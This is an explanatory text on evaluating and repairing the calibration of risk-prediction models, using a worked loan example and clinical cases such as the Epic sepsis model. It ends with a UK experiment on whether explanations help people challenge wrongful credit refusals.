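For the loan data, the first point lies on the diagonal, at 0.05. The next two lie above it, at observed rates of 0.20 and 0.30, and the last lies below it, at 0.40. A line through the points crosses the diagonal at a predicted risk of about 0.33. The diagram should also show how many applicants have each score, because the first point represents 400 applicants and the last only 100.

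Most real models give nearly everyone a different score, so there is no group of people with exactly the same prediction. The usual solution is to sort people into bins, such as those scoring between 0.1 and 0.2, and plot one point per bin.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A borrower who defaults adds 0.25 to the total if the prediction was 0.50, and 0.9025 if it was 0.05. The Brier score for the loan data is 0.1328.

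No forecast has a lower (better) expected Brier score than the true probabilities. If 40% of a group will default, predicting 0.40 for every member gives an expected score of 0.24, while predicting 0.50 gives 0.25. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the calibration gap, which is the 0.10 difference between the predicted and actual default rates.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, so that the score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

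| Part | What it measures | Loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average squared gap between predicted and observed rates | 0.0023 |
| Resolution | How far the groups' observed rates differ from the overall rate | 0.0139 |
| Uncertainty | The score from giving everyone the overall rate, 0.175 × 0.825 | 0.1444 |

Correcting every prediction to the observed rate would reduce the Brier score only from 0.1328 to 0.1305, so a reviewer cannot judge calibration from the score alone. The score also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Predicting the average rate for everyone gives a score of 0.25 if half of them have the outcome, but about 0.01 if only 1% do.

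### How the expected calibration error misleads

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the sizes of the gaps, weighted by the number of people in each group. For the loan data, it is 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.035. The ECE is popular because it reduces the reliability diagram to one number, but that number can mislead in several ways.

The ECE depends on how the scores are binned. If one bin contained everyone who scored 0.25 or 0.50, the predicted total for these 250 people would be 87.5 defaults, compared with 85 actual defaults. The underestimate at 0.25 and the overestimate at 0.50 would nearly cancel, and the ECE would fall to 0.020. With everyone in a single bin, it would be 0.015. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can hide calibration error but never add any.

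The useless model from the first section, which gives everyone the average risk (here 0.175), would have a perfect ECE of zero. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show that such a result is fragile in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* In their example, 75% of people have the outcome and the model gives everyone 0.75. If the model instead gives 0.749 to the people who will have the outcome and 0.751 to those who won't, each score changes by only 0.001, but the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.376 because everyone with the same score now has the same outcome. A bin from 0.7 to 0.8 would contain both scores, so the error measured within it would be almost zero.

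Finally, sampling noise pushes the ECE upward. If a bin contains 100 people with a true risk of 50%, and the model correctly predicts 0.50 for them, the observed rate will still rarely be exactly 50%. Its standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and the average size of the gap between the observed and predicted rates is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. The ECE ignores the signs of these gaps, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. With the group sizes in the loan data, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.017 on average, half the value the bank observed.

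Using more bins reduces cancellation but increases noise, because each bin contains fewer people. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the effect of this noise for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. If a model is perfectly calibrated and its scores are evenly spread, doubling the number of bins roughly doubles the false error. They also restate an earlier proof that no method can reliably estimate the true ECE from a sample, however large, without assumptions about how smoothly the error varies from one score to the next.

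Different measures can rank models differently. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares several models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. One model had a better Brier score than a simpler one (0.141 against 0.191) but a worse ECE (0.118 against 0.099). Its calibration slope was 2.69, so its predictions were much too close together.

### Smooth curves and bands

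A reviewer can fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes instead of binning them. The average distance between this curve and the diagonal is called the integrated calibration index (ICI), a smooth version of the ECE. The ICI depends on the smoothing method, but it doesn't usually jump suddenly, as the ECE can when a bin's edge is moved.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) use the data to set the bins. Their method, CORP, assumes only that the observed rate should not fall as the score rises. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower observed rate than the group below it, CORP merges the two. Anyone who applies it to the same data gets the same diagram. In the loan data, the observed rate already rises with each score, so CORP would leave all four groups separate.

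Either kind of curve needs a band to show uncertainty. A confidence band surrounds the curve and shows where the true curve could plausibly lie, while a consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far a perfectly calibrated model's curve could stray from it by chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because they show directly whether chance could explain the gaps between the curve and the diagonal. In the loan data, the 95% consistency band at a score of 0.15 runs from about 0.11 to 0.19, so the observed rate of 0.20 lies just outside it.

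An older approach, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, combines the gaps between predicted and observed risks into a single p-value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because a p-value does not show which predictions are wrong or by how much. The test can also miss serious errors when the sample is small and flag trivial ones when it is very large.

### Correcting for noise

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) proposes four corrections. Global Inversion, which usually removed the most bias, shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the estimated true gaps and the noise together would produce the observed average. If noise alone could account for that average, the corrected value is zero.

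This correction reduces the ECE for the four groups in the loan data from 0.035 to about 0.031. The change is small because most of the gaps are large compared with the noise. If each group had a quarter as many applicants and the same default rates, the corrected value would be zero, which would mean only that the sample was too small to tell whether the model was calibrated.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the corrections on data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack patients. They built one model from 8,830 patients and another from only 500, then measured the ICI of both in samples of different sizes, averaging over 100 repetitions:

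| Patients in the test sample | Larger model, uncorrected | Larger model, corrected | Smaller model, uncorrected | Smaller model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

"Larger" and "smaller" refer to the number of patients used to build the model. The larger model's uncorrected error fell by two thirds as the test sample grew, although the model never changed. With 500 test patients, its error was almost the same as the 0.0120 that noise would give a perfectly calibrated model. The correction removed much, but not all, of the error caused by noise. In simulations with substantial true error, Global Inversion sometimes overcorrected.

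The bias also affects the usual confidence intervals for these measures, which come from resampling the data. Resampling adds more noise, so the intervals shift upward and never include zero, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. In the self-harm study, for example, one model had an ECE of 0.082 with an interval from 0.075 to 0.158.

### Comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, needs no bins or smoothing. The reviewer sorts people by score, subtracts each person's score from their outcome, multiplies each difference by the next person's, and averages the products.

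For example, suppose two neighbours both score 0.50 but their true risk is 0.40. The product of their errors is 0.25 if both default or neither does, which happens 52% of the time, and −0.25 if only one does. The average is 0.01, the square of the 0.10 gap between score and true risk. If their true risk were 0.50, the average would be zero, so noise doesn't push this measure upward. Distant errors in opposite directions also cannot cancel, because the measure compares only neighbours.

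In Chatterjee and Barber's simulations, and in tests of four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, rankECE was closer than binned estimates to the true squared error or the best available estimate of it. Using ten bins worked well for only two of the four language models.

The rankECE measure is still noisy in small samples. Its standard error with 1,000 people is about 0.004 by Chatterjee and Barber's formula, for a calibrated model with continuous scores spread roughly like those in the loan data. The squared error in the loan data is only 0.0023, so a test based on rankECE would probably miss it.

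Other methods also avoid bins. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that estimating the average absolute gap only requires knowing whether each prediction is too high or too low, which is easier than estimating the true risk. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* describes a method that keeps a running total of actual minus expected outcomes, from the lowest score to the highest. The total should stay near zero for a calibrated model. For the loan data, it is 0 after the first group, then 17.5, 25 and 15.

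### How many cases are enough

A correction cannot make up for having too few patients in a test. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests, each with 100 patients, of a COVID-19 model that they assumed was perfectly calibrated. Where the model predicted a risk of 0.90, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1. A single test of this size could therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

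A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it when drawing a calibration curve. The loan data have 175 defaults, which is slightly too few. Riley and colleagues recommend instead calculating the sample size for each model from the precision needed. For the COVID-19 model, they wanted a confidence interval for the slope no wider than 0.3, which required 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients but made the calibration curve only slightly more precise.

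They add that the curve should at least be precise around the scores where decisions change. The bank lends to applicants who score below 0.22. The 350 applicants who scored 0.15 had an observed default rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 24%, so the bank cannot be sure that lending to this group is profitable. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would take about 1,500 applicants with this score.

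### Why errors near the threshold matter most

The largest gap in the loan data is at a predicted risk of 0.50, where only 40% of applicants defaulted. This error does not affect the decision, because the bank should refuse these applicants at either risk. If the observed rates are the true ones, none of the model's errors affects a decision, because all four groups are on the correct side of the 0.22 cutoff.

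A smaller calibration error could cost the bank more money. Suppose the model gave the 350 applicants whose true risk is 0.20 a score of 0.23 instead of 0.15. The ECE would fall from 0.035 to 0.028 because their scores would be closer to their true risk. But the bank would now refuse them all and lose the average profit of 2 on each loan, or 700 in total.

Net benefit measures the effect of a model on decisions. At a threshold t, it is

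TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

For the bank, TP is the number of refused applicants who would have defaulted, FP is the number of refused applicants who would have repaid, and n is the number of applicants. The last factor is the weight given to each wrong refusal. At a threshold of 0.22 it is 22/78, or about 0.28, because refusing a good applicant costs the bank 22 and accepting a bad one costs it 78.

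| Policy | Refused, would default | Refused, would repay | Net benefit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Refuse everyone | 175 | 825 | −0.058 | 0 |
| Use the model | 85 | 165 | 0.038 | 7,500 |

The model's net benefit of 0.038 is worth 3 per applicant (0.038 × 78), which accounts for its extra profit of 3,000 compared with lending to everyone. A lender using the useless model that assigns everyone 0.175 would lend to everyone, so that model's net benefit is zero despite its perfect ECE.

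*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that these comparisons amount to two calibration checks. Using the model is better than lending to everyone if more than 22% of the refused applicants would default, and better than refusing everyone if fewer than 22% of the accepted ones do. The actual rates are 34% and 12%, so the model passes both checks. A model can pass both and still make some wrong decisions. If the applicants who scored 0.15 had defaulted 24% of the time, the bank would have lost money on them, but the default rate among all accepted applicants would still have been only 14%.

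*Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model for patients with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, but where it predicted 30%, the observed risk was around 20%. That error would hardly affect decisions, because these patients would count as very high-risk either way.

A model can also be useful despite widespread miscalibration. The ovarian tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues examined in 2024 underestimated risk almost throughout its range, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. At every threshold from 5% to 40%, it still had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one. At 10%, its net benefit was only slightly higher than that of operating on everyone (0.44 against 0.43).

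### What a reviewer should ask for

Van Calster and colleagues consider four results essential for a medical model: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. To check calibration properly, a reviewer should ask the provider for:

- The scores and outcomes themselves, without names, so that she can redraw the curve and change the bins.
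- An account of whose outcomes are missing, such as those of refused applicants.
- A smooth calibration plot with a band and the number of people at each score.
- The ratio of actual to expected outcomes, the intercept and the slope, each with a confidence interval.
- For any ECE, the number of bins, how the provider chose them, and the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get in a sample of that size.
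- The number of people who scored close to the decision threshold, and the range of true rates that their outcomes allow.
- Net benefit across all the thresholds that users might reasonably choose, compared with treating everyone the same way.

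## Calibration across groups, sites and time

A calibration curve averages over everyone in the test data, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the bank's model gives 200 applicants a score of 0.20, and 40 of them default. The model looks perfectly calibrated at that score. But if 10 of the 100 applicants in group A default and 30 of the 100 in group B, the score is 0.10 too high for group A and 0.10 too low for group B. With its threshold of 0.22, the bank lends to all 200, earning an average of 12 per loan to group A and losing an average of 8 per loan to group B.

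*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* describes a possible real case of miscalibration across groups. A model of hospital deaths among 487 stroke patients in northern Israel predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. Predicted and actual deaths both total 41, but only because the researchers tested the model on the same patients they used to fit it. With so few deaths, the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak (p = 0.048).

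### Multicalibration

Checking a few large groups may not be enough. In the table, 200 applicants again score 0.20:

| Actual defaults | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Group B | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Groups A and B each have 20 defaults per 100 people, and so do the younger and older applicants. Checking calibration separately in each of these four populations would reveal no error, although the score is wrong by 0.10 for every combination of group and age.

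Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A model is multicalibrated for a list of groups if, among the people in each group who score v, the outcome rate is within a small tolerance, α, of v. The groups may overlap and need not involve race or sex. The list could include every group defined by a combination of four features. One purpose is to stop a bank from assigning everyone in a poor community the community's average risk, which would be calibrated for the community but unfair to its reliable borrowers.

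Their algorithm starts from any model's scores:

1. Sort the scores into narrow bins.
2. For each group and bin, compare the average score with the observed rate.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift those people's scores by the gap.
4. Check again, because correcting one group can upset another that overlaps with it. Stop when no gap is too large.

The process must end because each shift reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true risks by the square of the gap, multiplied by the share of people whose scores moved. In the opening example, correcting the scores for groups A and B to 0.10 and 0.30 reduces the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. For the same reason, multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that its squared error need not exceed that of the best model in any comparison set by more than 6α.

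The amount of data that the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding more groups requires little extra data. However, halving the tolerance α multiplies the requirement by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by almost 3.

According to *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), companies have seldom used multicalibration because most methods require someone to list the groups, scale badly, or may harm other measures of performance. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) adds that the correction uses up data that could have trained a better model, and that repeatedly rounding the scores makes errors build up. A provider's claim may also be hard to verify. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can be computationally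 harder than learning a multicalibrated model. With a short list of named groups, though, a reviewer can check each one.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) applied the algorithm to models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The study used 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital and measured the average ECE across groups that combined ethnicity and gender, such as Asian women. Correcting for ethnicity and gender separately reduced the average ECE from 0.083 to 0.074, and correcting for the combinations reduced it to 0.065. The AUC stayed at 0.85.

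The remaining error is well above the tolerance of 0.01 that Lett and colleagues set. Some of it is probably noise, which inflates the ECE in small groups, and American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 427 of the visits. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a larger study in which Barda and colleagues recalibrated heart and fracture risk scores, using more than a million patients for each score. They avoided very small groups by requiring at least 5,000 people in each.

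### Why calibrated scores produce unequal error rates

Suppose the model gives every applicant in two groups a score of either 0.10 or 0.40, and both scores are correct in both groups. The bank refuses everyone who scores 0.40.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.10 | 80 people, 8 default | 40 people, 4 default |
| Score 0.40 | 20 people, 8 default | 60 people, 24 default |
| Default rate | 16% | 28% |
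| Refused, among those who would repay | 12 of 84 (14%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |
| Accepted, among those who would default | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |

A reliable borrower in group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group A, although the scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite several proofs that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. The central argument is short. Let p be a group's default rate, a the average score of its members who default, and b the average score of those who repay. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their overall average equals the default rate:

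pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to b = p(1 + b − a)

Now suppose that a and b are the same in two groups but p is different. The equation can hold for both groups only if 1 + b − a is zero, which makes b = 0 and a = 1. The model would have to give every defaulter a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Any less perfect model that is calibrated in both groups must give different average scores to their defaulters, their repayers or both. (The proof is about average scores. The share of wrong refusals at one particular threshold could still match by coincidence.)

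Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not always a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain every day and city B a 20% chance, and it does rain on 80% of days in city A and 20% in city B. City A's mayor could complain that the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on days that turned out sunny, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

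They also acknowledge the main objection, which is that calibration takes existing risks as given. Group B may default more often because past discrimination has left its members with lower salaries, and a regulator might then want to equalise error rates. Here, to reduce group B's wrong refusals to 14%, the bank would have to lend to about 43 of the 60 people in group B who score 0.40, losing an average of 18 per loan. It would then accept 76% of group B's defaulters, compared with 50% of group A's, so the other error rate would still differ. A reviewer should report calibration and both error rates for each group, because choosing between them is a decision about fairness that the data cannot settle.

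### The Epic sepsis model

Moving a model to a new site can worsen its calibration for everyone. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 27,697 of the university's patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was only 0.63, and its calibration was poor. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33% sensitivity). About one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

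Epic had reported better results, partly because it had used billing codes to define sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as a feature, which is close to a leak because a doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection. Later research across several hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

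In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and which hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

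The scores run from 0 to 100, but they are not percentages. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 hospital visits. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the ECE under three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | ECE |
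|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.05 |
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.06 |

These errors are large for a condition as rare as sepsis. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a lower ECE under all three definitions (0.029, 0.012 and 0.020). The scores may still be useful for ranking patients, as the AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94 suggest, but a doctor should not read a score of 60 as a 60% risk.

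### Kidney models on a second dataset

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using data on 400 patients from a hospital in India. On 61 held-out patients, all five had an AUC of 1.00, and the best-calibrated version of each had an ECE between 0.000 and 0.022. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the AUCs of these versions fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about the same as guessing, and their ECEs rose to between 0.68 and 0.76.

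Eniolade mainly blames the difference in how common the disease was, 62.5% in the Indian data and 23.7% in the Boston data, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A model that gave every Boston patient a risk of 62.5% would have an ECE of only 0.39. A model that predicted kidney disease with certainty for all 97 patients would have an ECE of 0.76, and four of the five models came close to that.

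The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 features, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian patients. Eniolade calls this a stress test, not an estimate of how the models would perform in a real clinic. It shows that an ECE of zero at one hospital doesn't guarantee good calibration at another. As with the X-ray models that failed at new hospitals, the reviewer needs outcomes from the site where people will use the model.

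### Three ways to repair calibration

Recalibration leaves the trained model alone and adds a function that converts its scores into better probabilities. Three methods are common:

- Temperature scaling divides every score's log-odds by one number, which pulls the scores towards 0.50 or pushes them away from it.
- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also raise or lower all the scores together.
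- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps to the observed rates, requiring only that the rate never fall as the score rises.

The table applies all three to the bank's trial, in which it lent to 1,000 applicants whatever their scores:

| Original score | Observed rate | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
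| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| ECE | | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0 |

The original ECE was 0.035, so temperature and Platt scaling barely helped. Temperature scaling cannot change a score of 0.50, because its log-odds are zero. Platt scaling works when the scores are all too high, too low, too extreme or too close together, but not when the errors follow a more complicated pattern. In *Identification of Cohorts with Inflammatory Bowel Disease Amidst Fragmented Clinical Databases*, for example, Platt scaling initially improved the Brier score from 0.0515 to 0.0461, but the final model still underestimated low risks and overestimated those above 0.4.

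Isotonic regression seems perfect here only because the table shows its results on the same data it was fitted to. It fits noise as closely as it fits real calibration errors. If the ten lowest-scoring applicants each have a true risk of 0.05, there is a 60% chance that none of them defaults, and isotonic regression would give them all a risk of exactly zero. It can also give people with different scores the same probability, which loses some of the model's ranking.

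Temperature scaling needs the least data because it estimates only one number. Platt scaling mainly estimates the calibration slope, so it needs about as many people as a precise check of the slope (949 in the COVID-19 example). Isotonic regression needs more because it estimates the rate separately in each part of the curve that matters, and a precise estimate at a single score can take about 1,500 people.

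Published comparisons often use much less data. *An Explainable and Fair AI Tool for PCOS Risk Assessment* (Khan and Tabassum, 2025) found that isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than Platt scaling for all three of its models (0.054 to 0.067, against 0.078 to 0.096). But it had only about 100 test patients, so chance could explain much of the difference. In Eniolade's study, which fitted the corrections to 60 patients, Platt scaling raised one model's ECE from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suggests that the disease did not become steadily more common as that model's scores rose, but this is hard to reconcile with the model's AUC of 1.00.

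A large improvement can also mean that the original probabilities were very bad. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that isotonic regression cut a model's Brier score from 0.105 to 0.042 without changing its AUC of 0.848. About 4.6% of the trials in the data had the outcome, so assigning every trial that risk would score about 0.044. Recalibration therefore took the probabilities from much worse than this simple guess to slightly better.

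None of the three methods can separate people with the same score, so they cannot fix the opening example, in which groups A and B both score 0.20. The bank would have to recalibrate each group separately. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical models, does this with Platt scaling, which preserves the ranking within each group but can change the order of people in different groups. Recalibrating by group also makes the score depend on group membership, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note can be illegal.

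Applying one correction to everyone can make one group's predictions worse in some respects. In *Development and validation of a prediction model for cardiovascular–kidney–metabolic syndrome progression*, a single correction improved the results overall. For people without high blood pressure, it brought the intercept closer to 0 (from −0.797 to −0.275) but moved the slope further from 1 (from 0.932 to 0.776).

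### How repair changes the explanations

The bank has told the applicant with all three problems that paying off her debt would reduce her score to 0.20, below the threshold of 0.22. If it then recalibrates the model with isotonic regression, 0.15 becomes 0.20 and 0.25 becomes 0.30. A score of 0.20, halfway between 0.15 and 0.25, becomes about 0.25, so the bank would refuse her even after she had paid off her debt. She would now need to fix any two of her three problems.

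Whether she gets the loan also depends on the recalibration method. She would get it with Platt scaling, which would raise her score from 0.20 to 0.218, but not with temperature scaling, which would raise it to 0.224. Nobody in the trial scored 0.20, so the trial offers no direct evidence about which adjusted score is right.

Her SHAP values also change. In the independent population, using isotonic regression and filling in the scores between the steps in the same way, they are:

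| | Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| After recalibration | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Recalibration can stop a missed payment from standing out in a bank's SHAP values, because it compresses the high scores that the missed payment helped to produce. Platt and temperature scaling are less disruptive if the bank calculates SHAP values on the log-odds scale, because they multiply every SHAP value by the same number and the order of the features stays the same.

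The bank should finish calibrating the model before it advises applicants, and calculate explanations from the final probabilities. If it recalibrates later, it should rerun the explanations it has already sent and tell applicants if their advice no longer works.

### Monitoring the model in use

A model that is well calibrated at launch can drift as the economy, the applicants or the way staff record data changes. Some warning signs appear immediately, but direct evidence about calibration has to wait for outcomes:

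| What to monitor | When it is available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Typical feature values and missing entries | Immediately | Different applicants or new recording practices |
| Average score and number of people near the threshold | Immediately | More decisions depend on small errors |
| Actual and expected outcomes, by group and site | After the outcomes | Calibration has drifted |
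| AUC | After the outcomes | The model ranks people less well |

Monitoring the AUC alone is not enough, because measures of ranking can stay the same while calibration gets worse. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model for drift every week for almost six months and found none, but they tracked only measures of ranking.

A single month's results are noisy, so KAISEN monitors models with a CUSUM chart, which adds up small discrepancies until the total is too large to put down to chance. Suppose the bank makes 100 loans a month and expects 13 defaults from each month's loans. For each month's loans, it adds the number of defaults minus 13 to a running total, subtracts 2.5 to allow for chance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If the default rate rises to 18%, the total grows by about 2.5 a month and reaches an alarm limit of 15 after roughly six months of loans. If it takes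 a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted, the alarm will sound about 18 months after the change.

Checking calibration using only the outcomes known so far gives a biased result. Suppose 120 of 1,000 one-year loans will default, at a steady rate through the year. After six months, 60 have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying. The default rate is 100% among loans with a known outcome and 6% among all loans, but the true one-year rate is 12%. A bank can avoid this bias by comparing loans at the same age, for example by checking six-month defaults against a six-month prediction.

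Hêche and colleagues had a similar problem with clinical trials. They planned to test their model on trials that had started most recently, but only short trials from that period had finished. They sorted the trials by completion date instead, which made the test data more like the training data.

### When predictions change the outcomes

Acting on a prediction can make a correct score look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients have a 40% risk of sepsis without treatment, and early treatment halves that risk. If all are treated, only 20 develop sepsis, so the model seems to have overestimated. If the hospital then recalibrates their scores to 20% and treats only patients above 30%, it will stop treating similar patients, and 40 in every 100 will develop sepsis.

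An alert can also make a wrong score look right. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that depends partly on whether doctors order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so a doctor who responds to an alert by ordering both may cause a patient to count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after hospitals adopted the new model, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, and those could have affected recorded rates in the same way, partly hiding any effect of the new alerts.

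Running a model silently avoids both problems, because the scores are hidden and cannot affect treatment. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way, as did Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Tuttle and colleagues used a version that had not been tuned to their hospitals. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every correct one. When they judged the predictions made throughout the stay, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. A monitoring plan should therefore state whether it counts hospital stays or individual predictions. Silent testing is easiest before launch. Wong and colleagues could not do it because their hospitals already relied on the alerts.

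The bank also doesn't see whether the people it refuses would have defaulted, so to keep checking its high scores it would have to lend to a small random sample of them. If the score is right, the bank would lose about 300 on a hundred loans to applicants who score 0.25, and it could estimate their default rate to within about 8 percentage points. It would lose about 2,800 on a hundred loans to applicants who score 0.50, so it might test mostly near the threshold, where an error is also most likely to change a decision.

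## Whether explanations and probabilities help people catch errors

In many high-risk uses, a person reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it. Legal oversight duties rely on this reviewer to notice errors, and explanations and probabilities are supposed to help. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people wrong outputs and counting how often they object. In several of these experiments, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate.

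### Wrong data and flawed logic

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran an experiment with 8,860 adults, which Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) describe in *Credit where credit is due*. Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card, then accepted or challenged the lender's decision. They did this for five applications, knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

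- Wrong input: the algorithm's data included a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed none.
- Over-reliance on one feature: the algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
- Relevant feature ignored: the algorithm did not consider the applicant's income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the same profiles and decisions, with one of four explanations assigned at random. The data-centred explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, their sources and the averages for past applicants, but did not show which items mattered. The features-based explanation listed only the features the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each. A third combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule.

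The table gives the share of correct judgements with the data-centred explanation, and the difference in percentage points for each of the other explanations. All differences of 2 points or more are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Data-centred | Features-based | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
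| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Over-reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Said they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident to disagree | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The data-centred explanation was best for helping people challenge flawed logic but slightly worse for helping them spot the wrong input. The decision rule did the most harm. Adding it to the combined explanation cut the share of people who challenged the over-reliance error from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule made sense. They also suggest that the wrong input was easier to spot in a shorter list. The experiment was not designed to test either idea.

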